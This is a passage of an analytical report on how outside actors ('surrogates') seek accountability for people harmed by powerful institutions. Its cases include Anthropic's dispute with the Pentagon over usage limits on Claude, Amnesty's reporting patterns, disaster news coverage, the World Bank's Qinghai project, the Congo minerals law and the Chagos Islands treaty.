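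US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and it later became part of Maven. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what went wrong.

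Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means that software kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

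Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly practical reasons. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government also had a serious argument. In a democracy, elected leaders and their officers decide how to fight, and a private company that can rule out lawful uses takes some of that decision from them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said his department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack would hardly have time for such a call. Michael also worried that the military has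 to trust whoever trains an AI model, because nobody can fully inspect one, and that a company with strong moral views might build them into the next version.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He set a deadline of 27 February and threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company provide Claude without limits. These were threats to substitute and to compel, in the terms used above.

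Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk in early March.

Anthropic estimated that the punishment could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the dispute meant for them. The expected retaliation, r in the earlier condition for when a surrogate acts, was therefore at least ten times the value of the contract, which few companies could accept.

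It is less clear how much the refusal hurt the government. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours. But replacing Claude took time, and in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. A supplier with the best product has some leverage even over a government that is punishing it, at least until a rival catches up.

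Anthropic gave up much of that leverage by promising an orderly handover. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, it said it would avoid "any disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions". This was probably wise, because an abrupt cutoff on the eve of a war could have endangered soldiers. But it also spared the Pentagon the months without supply that make a refusal damaging.

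### What the American courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power over disputes about one of them.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had no sound basis for calling it a risk. The government had set out its reasoning in a single four-page memorandum. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. She also thought the threats contradicted each other, since a supplier can hardly be both essential to national security and a saboteur. She accepted that the Pentagon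 can choose any AI supplier it wants, but found that it had broken the law by trying to cripple the one it rejected.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential throughout. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic.

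The judges disagreed mainly about whether a "supply chain risk" has to involve bad intentions. The law describes someone who might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant spies and saboteurs. The majority held that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deception by hostile actors. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk just for being willing to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

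CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling a troubling precedent that could turn the law into a means of coercing suppliers. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, backed Anthropic in court and so is not neutral, but Henderson makes much the same point. If the ruling stands, a supplier that sets limits openly runs a greater risk than one that sets none. The majority's reading does have some merit, because a soldier is just as exposed when a weapon fails because of its maker's principles as when it fails through sabotage.

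On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The request was still pending at the start of December 2026. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Judge Lin's ruling against the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic still stands.

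### Does a limit on domestic surveillance protect foreigners?

Anthropic's limit does not directly protect non-Americans. It covers mass surveillance of Americans, and the same terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. When someone reposted Amodei's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Anthropic therefore thought mass surveillance of non-Americans was "just fine".

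The omission matters more than it would have a decade ago. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that at the time of the Snowden revelations, American agencies did not have enough people to go through all the data they collected. That shortage protected foreigners as well as Americans. AI removes it, and Anthropic's contract would have given only Americans another protection in its place.

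Drawing the line at domestic surveillance is reasonably defensible. Every large state spies abroad, so a supplier that ruled out foreign intelligence would probably have had no contract to attach conditions to. Domestic surveillance also threatens the journalists, activists and opposition politicians who can bring outsiders' grievances to American voters. Restricting it therefore helps protect outsiders, but only indirectly, and only if voters care.

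The limit on autonomous warfare does more for outsiders, because American weapons are mostly aimed at them. But Anthropic justified it on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, so the justification weakens as the models improve. The limit also lets people approve targets that software has suggested, however quickly they do it. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The attack on Iran began the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. Nothing publicly known about the school in Minab suggests that either limit would have saved it.

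Anthropic also could not have found out whether the Pentagon kept to the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual and that the company could not see the military's prompts. Anthropic would have had to rely on a leak, as Microsoft did. Smith told his staff that Microsoft applies its ban on mass surveillance of civilians in every country, so that ban at least covered outsiders.

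## Which outsiders get a surrogate

The cases so far give too favourable a picture, because in each of them a third party acted. Airwars investigated the deaths at Ras Isa, The Gambia sued on behalf of the Rohingya, and reporters identified the missile at Minab. When a harmed group attracts no surrogate, there is no investigation or lawsuit to write about. Whether a surrogate represents people faithfully becomes a question only once they have one, and most harmed groups probably never do.

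Nobody keeps a full list of the people whom states have harmed, so it is hard to be more precise. Natural disasters are easier to count, because a research centre records them whether or not journalists cover them. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, compared that record with the archives of American television and found that the networks' evening news had covered about one disaster in ten.

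Need alone does not decide which outsiders get help, and the earlier condition for when a surrogate acts, w × h + b > c + r, suggests why. Only h, the harm the surrogate expects to prevent, depends much on need. Two groups that have suffered equally can still differ in the surrogate's concern for them (w), its own benefit from acting (b), its costs (c) and the retaliation it expects (r).

### What Amnesty International wrote about

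Amnesty International's mandate covers every country, and it accepts no government money for its research, so it should be freer than most surrogates to focus on the countries where the need is greatest. In *Transnational Information Politics*, Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) tested whether it did by counting 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty published about individual countries between 1986 and 2000.

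Rwanda was the only country with one of the ten deadliest wars of the period that was also among the ten countries Amnesty covered most. Sudan's war killed the most people, about 1.26 million, but Sudan was not among the ten Amnesty covered most. Amnesty issued 136 press releases about the United States, more than about any other country, compared with 103 about the United Kingdom and 64 about Rwanda, where there had been a genocide.

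This comparison is a little unfair, because Amnesty traditionally worked on political prisoners and began reporting on abuses in war only in 1993. Ron and his colleagues therefore analyzed data from 148 countries using a regression, which estimates the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. Their model predicts the logarithm of the number of publications, so a coefficient of 0.5883 for repression means one more point on a five-point scale multiplies the expected number of press releases by e^0.5883, or about 1.8, an increase of about 80%. The other percentages below come from their coefficients in the same way.

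| Difference between countries or years | Press releases | Background reports |
|---|---|---|
| Repression one point worse on a five-point scale | +80% | +25% |
| A further 1% of the population killed in war | +10% | +5% |
| An economy twice as large | +9% | No clear effect |
| Twice as much US military aid | No clear effect | About +3%, on weak evidence |
| One more story about abuses in both *The Economist* and *Newsweek* | +24% | No clear effect |
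| One more publication of the same kind the year before | +15% | +10% |

Repression had a large effect on the number of press releases Amnesty issued, which is to its credit. But in a country of ten million people, two magazine stories were associated with a larger rise in press releases than 100,000 deaths in war were. This comparison somewhat overstates the magazines' influence, because the repression score already captures part of what happens in a war, and because Ron and colleagues found in monthly data that press releases and news coverage influenced each other.

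Amnesty's staff had reasons for giving attention to rich countries. "The fish stinks from the head," one manager told the researchers, meaning that smaller countries copy larger ones. Others wanted to show critics in poor countries that Amnesty was not biased towards the West. But some worried about the influence of the media, and one said Amnesty's work on Afghanistan had shrunk when Western journalists left.

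The preference for powerful countries may help people a powerful state has harmed. A Yemeni family bombed by the United States might attract more attention than one bombed by a poor neighbour. The study supports this only indirectly, because it mostly measures attention to abuses inside a country, not to what its forces do abroad. It also counts documents and leaves out urgent appeals and private lobbying, and its data end in 2000.

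Later research is consistent with the finding about the media. In *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations*, Rodgers (2009) found that both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had adapted their organisation and campaigns to what the global media wanted. *Information Politics versus Organizational Incentives* adds that news coverage pressures such organisations to comment even when their information is poor. Victims in the news may therefore get more statements without better investigations.

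The political scientist Clifford Bob studied the same market from the victims' side. He had called global civil society a "Darwinian marketplace" in which desperate groups compete for attention and money, and his book *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) examines how a few of them succeed. The Ogoni, a small people in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta, were one such group. They wanted political autonomy and a share of the oil revenue, but foreign NGOs showed little interest at first. The Ogoni gained support after they put more emphasis on the pollution from Shell's operations, which environmental groups abroad already cared about. Neighbouring peoples with similar grievances remained almost unknown.

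Bob concludes that movements have to fit the priorities of distant supporters, and that help goes to those who market themselves best. If he is right, selection can reduce fidelity before a surrogate acts. The Ogoni did object to the pollution, but a campaign that began with what foreigners cared about was not quite the one they had first wanted. Bob relies on case studies, and the Amnesty data support him only partly. Ron and his colleagues expected countries with more NGOs to get more coverage, since local activists can attract foreign ones, but found no clear effect. However, the number of registered NGOs is a poor measure of how well a movement markets itself, so this is only weak evidence against Bob.

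### When the news is full

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected about 40,000. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a very similar storm had killed 250 people when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid.

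Two storms prove little, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They could not simply compare disasters that made the news with those that did not, because a worse disaster attracts more coverage and more aid even if coverage has no effect on aid. They needed something that changed the coverage but had nothing to do with the victims' needs. They used two such things:

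- *The Olympic Games*, which take up time on the news and have no connection with how severe a foreign flood is.
- *News pressure*, the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These effects are large, given that about 10% of disasters made the news and about 20% received relief.

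Television coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that would be covered only on a quiet news day. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. Coverage matters most for disasters between the extremes, since a catastrophe like the 2004 tsunami will get aid without it and a minor landslide will not get aid even with it.

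Some disaster victims are less likely to get news coverage even when there is little other news. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought must kill 40,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage, and that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

The first ratio is so large partly because deaths have little effect on coverage. In their estimates, ten times as many deaths raises the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points. Since 40,000 is roughly 10^4.6, the ratio amounts to a gap of about 46 points between a volcano and a drought with the same death toll. The African disadvantage, a ratio of 40 or roughly 10^1.6, amounts to about 16 points. The 40,000 figure also rests on the strong assumption that a tenfold increase in deaths has the same effect at every scale, from one death to tens of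 thousands. The 46-point gap is still very large. A drought kills slowly, so there may be no particular day on which an editor would treat it as news.

Nobody is to blame for a natural disaster, so these are not cases of accountability. They matter here because they show how uneven foreign news coverage is, and a Dutch bank or a Canadian minister cannot react to an abuse that neither has heard of. The data are also old, and news websites don't have the half-hour limit of a television broadcast, so an Olympic final may now displace less foreign news. Coverage is still uneven, however. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that coverage rose with the number of deaths, but that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still received more of it than floods and droughts.

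### What governments say to allies and rivals

A government choosing whose victims to speak for also has to consider its relations with the state that harmed them. The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review makes these choices visible. Every member state is supposed to have its human rights record reviewed regularly by other governments, which question it and make recommendations.

Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used data from these reviews to show that governments' commonly assumed tendency to condemn rivals and spare friends depends on the subject. Governments tend to question rivals about matters that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer ones with friends. A friend might recommend better schools for disabled children, for example, while a rival asks about political prisoners.

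This selection is subtler than silence. An ally that makes ten recommendations appears to be doing its job, even if none of them mentions the people the state has tortured. Counting recommendations would miss this bias. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) reports that, in every region, states with worse records on civil and political rights generally receive more recommendations. The reviews therefore do seem to identify the worst offenders, even if each government is selective about what it says to them.

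Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that the governments most willing to criticise are often the least useful. Adversaries are quick to condemn abuses, but their criticism often provokes a backlash. Friends and allies have more influence but are reluctant to impose serious penalties. This puts people harmed by a state with many allies at a disadvantage, because the governments best able to help them also have the most to lose by trying.

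The review is a weak test of selectivity because making a recommendation requires little of a government. Governments would probably be more selective about which outsiders they defend if they had to give up trade or intelligence, and prosecutors' preference for defendants whose own states will not defend them is consistent with this. A reviewed state can also refuse to take part. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025, according to CGLJ's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025), and the Human Rights Council could only urge it to cooperate so that the review could be held a year later.

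Outsiders who find a surrogate at one stage of accountability may therefore not find one at another. The Amnesty study suggests that victims of a rich, prominent state have a fairly good chance of finding someone to publicise what happened, while Terman's work suggests that they will struggle to find a government to punish that state. The families from Ras Isa had roughly this experience.

### Paying to punish a wrong done to someone else

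All these surrogates depend to some extent on donors, viewers or voters who mind when someone wrongs a stranger. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher measured how much such people will pay to punish the wrongdoer.

Sixty-six students in Zurich played an anonymous game in groups of three for real money. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to Player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to punish A, who lost three points for each point C spent. C gained nothing by punishing, so a selfish C would never do it.

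At each level below an equal split, about 60% of the Cs said they would punish. If A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's total by 42. An A who kept everything therefore ended up with 58 points on average, compared with 50 for sharing equally. The condition q × s > g was not met, because the expected sanction was 42 and the gain was 50.

Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because there was only one third party. If a second C had punished as much as the first, A would have expected to lose 84 points and would have done better to share. They also report that third parties punish less than victims do. The willingness to punish extends beyond Swiss students. Jarrett describes experiments by Joseph Henrich and his colleagues with 1,762 people in 15 societies, in which people in every society paid to punish unfairness, though to different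 degrees.

The Zurich students did not know who the victim was. In 2006 Helen Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr published a similar experiment with two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, in which the punisher knew which group each player belonged to. Punishers protected victims who belonged to their own group much more than victims who belonged to the other, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders behaved unfairly more often when the punisher came from their own group, seemingly because they expected leniency.

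This would help explain why states with large Muslim populations backed The Gambia's case for the mostly Muslim Rohingya, though they may have had other reasons. It also suggests a general problem for outsiders. The people with the most leverage over a powerful state are usually its own citizens and allies, who are less likely to regard the victims as their own.

The experiment does not prove that group membership itself caused the difference. Goette, Huffman and Meier point out that researchers cannot assign people to ethnic groups at random, as they can with artificial groups in a laboratory, so something else about the two peoples might matter. Research on the offender's group is mixed. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) report that third parties often punish offenders from other groups more harshly, but sometimes do the opposite, for instance when they are very certain of the offender's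 guilt. If that holds outside the laboratory, thorough evidence may be especially useful against a friendly state. But people in these experiments play games for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence about the public whose support surrogates need than about what governments will do.

### Is uneven attention better than none?

Even a surrogate who helps only a few victims may be better than none, and may protect the others too. There is some evidence for this. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* covers prosecutions in 100 countries and reports that they improved human rights protection and deterred abuses in other countries. A Human Rights Watch manager told Ron and his colleagues that American conduct at Guantánamo lowered standards for everyone, which implies that work on one famous prison can help inmates elsewhere.

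Whether uneven attention deters a state from harming the victims that surrogates ignore depends on what the state can predict. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the state gains 100 by not complying and loses 400 if sanctioned, so it complies if the chance of a sanction is above 0.25.

If surrogates take up 30% of abuses and the state cannot tell which, its expected loss from abusing either of two groups is 0.3 × 400 = 120, and it leaves both alone. Suppose instead that it knows one group is popular abroad and the other is not, so that the chances of a surrogate taking up an abuse are 0.55 and 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the expected losses are now 220 and 20, so the state abuses only the second group.

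The reply is stronger when surrogates are scarcer. If they can manage an average chance of only 0.2, dividing their efforts equally gives the state an expected loss of 80 for harming each group, which protects neither. Concentrating on one group raises its chance to 0.4 and the expected loss to 160, which protects that group. This case may be more realistic, since so many victims seem to get no attention. It justifies concentrating on some victims, but not choosing the ones who appeal most to foreign donors.

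Uneven attention can also harm the people it misses. A state that needs somewhere to test a weapon or dump waste may move the harm from people with foreign supporters to people without any, who are then worse off than if neither group had supporters.

Evidence suggests that at least one government has taken foreign attention into account. The economists Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared daily data on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011 with American television news coverage. They found that Israeli attacks were more likely just before days when predictable events, such as an election, would dominate the news, but found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks. The finding is about the timing of attacks rather than the choice of victims, but a government that can follow the news calendar can presumably also notice which victims foreigners ignore.

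Surrogates can correct for some of this. One Amnesty manager said the organisation deliberately raised money through its work on high-profile countries and spent part of it on less visible ones. But Amnesty tended to write about the countries it had written about the year before, partly because contacts and expertise take years to build. This makes it hard for even a willing organisation to start helping a group that nobody has helped yet.

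## Whose interests surrogates serve once they act

People who find a surrogate may still get a result they did not want. In the three cases below, the surrogate won at least part of what it asked for, but people still argue about whether those affected were better off. The arguments concern who chose the standard, whom the surrogate consulted, who gained and who could object.

### Settlers and herders in Qinghai

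In 1999 the World Bank was preparing to lend China $40 million to resettle 57,775 poor farmers within the western province of Qinghai. The farmers grew rain-fed crops in the mountains of eastern Qinghai. The project would move them about 450 kilometres, to dry land in Dulan County that a new dam and canals would irrigate. Herders grazed their animals on this land, which lies in a prefecture that China designates as autonomous for Mongols and Tibetans.

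All these people were Chinese citizens, but they were outsiders to the Bank, the power-wielder in this case. Governments vote on its loans, and neither the farmers nor the herders had much influence over how any government voted.

The settlers stood to gain irrigated land, schools and clinics. About 4,000 people who already lived on the land or used it would have to give some of it up or change how they worked. World Bank Inspection Panel's *The Qinghai Project* (2000) sets out how many of those 4,000 the project's surveys had reached:

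| People already using the land | Number | Households surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Herders who leased land at the site | 352 people in 63 households | 100% |
| Herders who crossed the site twice a year with their animals | 2,411 people in 289 households | 0% |
| Farmers on an older irrigation system | 1,237 people in 248 households | 32% |

The surveys therefore missed the largest group completely. They also included only three Tibetan households in the whole area that would receive the settlers.

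The Bank's Inspection Panel has three members, reports to the Bank's Board, and investigates complaints that the Bank has broken its own rules. Normally the affected people or a local representative must make the complaint, but a foreign organisation may do so in exceptional cases where nobody local can. The International Campaign for Tibet, an American NGO, used this exception on 18 June 1999. Its *Request for Inspection* (1999) argued that nobody in Dulan could safely complain, because Chinese courts had jailed Tibetans who objected to Chinese settlement. The NGO had letters from Tibetans in the county who opposed the project, and one of the writers asked it to appeal to the world's governments.

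The Campaign judged the Bank by the Bank's own policies, including those on indigenous peoples, resettlement and the environment, which the Bank could hardly refuse to recognise. It was less obvious that the Campaign could speak for everyone it named. Its letters came from Tibetans, but by the Bank's figures Mongols made up 69% of the people in the immediate project area, and the arrival of the settlers would have reduced their share to 4.5%.

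Six days after the complaint, the Board approved the loan but froze the money for Qinghai until the Panel had reported. It never ruled on whether the Campaign could represent the local people and was therefore entitled to request an investigation. MacNeill, who chaired the Panel at the time, writes in *Response to Mallaby's "NGOs Fighting Poverty Hurting the Poor"* that the Board ordered the investigation on its own authority because a ruling would have embarrassed China.

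The Panel found that the Bank's managers had broken seven of its ten main safeguard policies. They had not required a full environmental assessment, although the project included a dam, irrigation and resettlement, and they had not seriously compared it with other ways of reducing poverty. People had to put their names on the questionnaires, even when asked whether they welcomed the settlers. The Panel's team visited with its own interpreters and heard many favourable comments. It also found what it called a "climate of fear", in which some people told the team they opposed the project despite what they saw as a great risk.

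In the summer of 2000, the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, proposed more studies and a new Board discussion a year later. Bretton Woods Project's *China project shakes Bank* (2000) reports that the American, Japanese and Dutch governments opposed the loan, and that China then withdrew the project and said it would use its own money.

### Did accountability go wrong in Qinghai?

Robert Wade, a political economist, had worked for the Panel, comparing the Bank's decisions with its rules. Wade (2009), in *Accountability gone wrong*, treats the affair as a fight over China involving the Bank, NGOs and the US government. The settlers' situation is the best reason to agree with his title. Most of those the Panel interviewed wanted to move, although it could not tell how well they understood the choice. The settlers outnumbered the 4,000 people directly affected at the destination by about fourteen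 to one, and no foreign organisation campaigned for them.

MacNeill defends the process against a similar charge by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who argued in 2004 that NGOs were blocking projects that would help the poor. He denies that campaigners had decided the Panel's conclusions beforehand. When NGOs complained about the Bujagali dam in Uganda, the Panel found that the Bank had followed most of its rules. He has also asked himself whom NGOs represent, but says he could ask the same of the authoritarian governments that sat on the boards he worked for.

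His defence of the investigation is convincing, since the Panel talked to settlers, herders and officials and learned things that the Bank's surveys could not have shown. He says much less about whether the outcome suited the people concerned. The letter-writers wanted no project at all, but others might have accepted a better one. The Panel found that villagers of several ethnic groups near the site liked the idea of a separate development plan for each group. When China withdrew the project, the risk of resettlement remained, but without the Bank's money for the settlers or its rules to protect the herders.

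The Chinese authorities had arrested Gabriel Lafitte, an Australian expert on Tibet, while he was interviewing people in the area. He did not see the withdrawal as a triumph either, and thought the Bank's clumsy involvement had seriously damaged Tibetan diplomacy. Yet he had also dismissed Wolfensohn's compromise, which would at least have kept the project under the Bank's rules for another year.

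The surrogates therefore did better with the standard and the information than with the sanction. The Campaign could start an investigation, but governments with their own reasons to confront or placate China decided what happened next, and they did not have to ask the herders whether they would rather lose the loan or have it fixed.

### Congolese miners and an American law

Enough and Global Witness campaigned for Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American minerals law. Congress wanted it to reduce the money that armed groups in eastern Congo made from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Many buyers found it easier to leave Congo than to trace their minerals and disclose the result, and they began leaving before the American financial regulator finished writing the detailed rules in 2012.

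The miners were outsiders both to the armed men who controlled many of the mines where they worked and to the foreign legislature that later changed the market for the minerals they dug up. They could not vote for that legislature. Advocacy groups had influenced it in order to protect the miners from the armed men.

It is uncertain how much of the law the two groups wrote. Rubenstein states that Enough and Global Witness drafted it with John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group, but her source is a blog post by Laura Seay, an academic critic of the campaign. Seay is also the source for the claim that the groups influenced who spoke at official hearings. Enough says that it attended the regulator's 2011 meeting on the rules but did not help organise it. It is much clearer that Congress relied on the two groups for its understanding of the conflict.

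They did some research among the people concerned. Global Witness published a survey of seven mining communities, but only in August 2012, two years after Congress passed the law. Several Congolese organisations were already working on the minerals trade. Eric Kajemba, a leader of one of them, said that he and his colleagues were not very happy with Enough or Global Witness but would work with them because they were "very influential".

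In a 2016 article, *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, the economists Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea compared infants born near the affected tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with infants born elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimate that the law raised the probability of an infant's death near the mines by at least 143%. They also found some evidence that mothers used less health care for their babies, which would make sense if families had lost their income.

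The estimate does not fully separate the law's effects from those of a mining ban. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, which also cost miners their income. The ban began two months after Congress acted and may have been partly a reaction to the law. If so, some of the ban's harm should be attributed to the law, but a campaigner in Washington could not easily have foreseen it.

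Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt studied violence between 2004 and 2015 in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018). They estimate that the law increased battles by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% in a territory with an average number of gold mines. Gold is much easier to smuggle than tin ore, so armed groups that lost money from tin had a reason to fight over gold. A group that can no longer tax miners may also start robbing them. These estimates are less certain than they look, because a large rebellion broke out in the east in 2012 for reasons that had little to do with American law.

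The campaigners reply that the law required companies to check their suppliers, not to boycott Congo, and they blame part of the early harm on Kabila's ban. Enough also cites a later survey by the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group. By 2016, about four in five of the tin, tantalum and tungsten miners it covered worked at sites where it found no armed group.

The reply and the criticism can both be right, since armed groups may have left many tin mines and caused more violence around gold mines. But the law's purpose was to reduce the conflict, and in 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits policies for Congress, reported that peace and security in Congo had not improved under the disclosure rule. Global Witness also reported in 2022 that the main scheme for certifying these minerals appeared to let smuggled minerals through. Publishing this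 was honest, since the finding damaged a system its own campaign had helped create.

The law probably harmed many miners' families in its first years, and there is only weak evidence that it later made up for this. Congolese organisations estimated that 5 to 12 million miners and dependants suffered. Such a wide range suggests that little was known about the people Congress was acting for.

### Mauritius and the Chagos islanders

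Mauritius, the surrogate in the Chagos case, has its own claim to the islands. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from its colony of Mauritius, which became independent three years later. By 1973 Britain had removed the islands' entire population of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Most of them ended up poor in Mauritius or Seychelles, and many of their families later moved to Britain.

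The islanders spent years suing Britain for the right to return. They won in the High Court in 2000, but the government barred them again in 2004, and the country's highest court upheld the bar by three votes to two in 2008. Mauritius got further by going to international bodies. In 2019, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had separated the islands unlawfully and must end its administration as soon as possible. The opinion was not binding, but the General Assembly then voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain leave.

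In May 2025 the two governments signed a treaty that would give Mauritius sovereignty over all the islands. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years and pay Mauritius an average of about £101 million a year. Mauritius could resettle Chagossians on the other islands, but not on Diego Garcia, where many of them or their parents were born. Britain would also put £40 million into a trust fund for Chagossians, which is less than Mauritius would receive in five months at the average rate.

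Mauritius had chosen a standard that suited its own claim. Its case was about the integrity of its territory when it was a colony, and the islanders' removal came into it mainly as a consequence of Britain's breach. Mauritius showed a recorded statement at the court's 2018 hearings by Liseby Elysé, who described how British officials had forced her off the islands. Her testimony was powerful, but she did not decide what Mauritius asked for. The court treated resettlement as a human rights question for the General Assembly to address while the islands' decolonisation was being completed.

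Chagossians took no direct part in the treaty negotiations, and many complained about this. Two women born on Diego Garcia, Bernadette Dugasse and Bertrice Pompe, persuaded an English judge to block the signing during the night before it was due. Another judge lifted the order later that day. In December 2025 the UN's committee on racial discrimination urged the governments not to ratify the treaty, partly because they had not obtained the Chagossians' free and informed consent.

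However, Chagossians disagree about what they want. Olivier Bancoult, who leads the Chagos Refugees Group in Mauritius and brought the main lawsuits against Britain, supports the treaty. Chagossian Voices, a group based in Britain, opposes it, and some of its supporters would rather live under British than Mauritian sovereignty. Mauritius therefore acted in line with what some Chagossians wanted and did not simply ignore the islanders, though it gave no group a veto.

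Chagossians' ability to object depends on where they live. Those in Mauritius can vote against the government that negotiated for them, but they are a tiny minority of the electorate. Those in Seychelles would need both citizenship and residence to vote in Mauritius or Britain. Britain has given many islanders and their descendants citizenship, so those who live there can now complain to their own members of Parliament. They are no longer affected outsiders in the narrow sense, but when Britain removed them or their parents from the islands, none of them could vote for its government.

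The treaty has not taken effect. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) reports that the British Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation and that the United States withdrew its support. It attributes the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the US military use the island for offensive operations against Iran. In September the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the agreement could not proceed without American backing. *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (Santos, 2026) describes the treaty as under review but not legally dead.

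In November the British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). The treaty was therefore signed but not in force at the start of December. Mauritius maintains that any talks about the base "must have Mauritius at the table", Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports. The islanders have been asking to take part in the talks in their own right.

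### Why fidelity slips

These surrogates may have been sincere even though their goals drifted away from those of the people affected. Some of the private labour schemes that Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald studied in 2013 had policies that workers did not seem to welcome. Most of the schemes relied on *proxy accountability*, in which managers answer to consumers or activists, rather than *beneficiary accountability*, in which they answer to the workers themselves, and this may be a common cause of such drift.

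Proxy accountability could lead to unwelcome policies even when the proxies mean well. A shopper can punish a brand over a photograph of a child at a sewing machine, so a scheme that answers to shoppers has good reason to ban child labour. Shoppers can less easily see whether the same factory pays for overtime or lets its workers bargain collectively. A sewing worker may care more about those things, and a sudden ban may cost her family a child's wage without getting that child into school.

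The benefit side of the earlier condition for when a surrogate acts, w × h + b, shows how the same pull affects its choice of campaign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that w, the weight it gives to outsiders, is 0.1 and that two campaigns cost the same:

- The campaign the affected want would prevent harm of 100 and bring in donations of 5, so its total is 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15.
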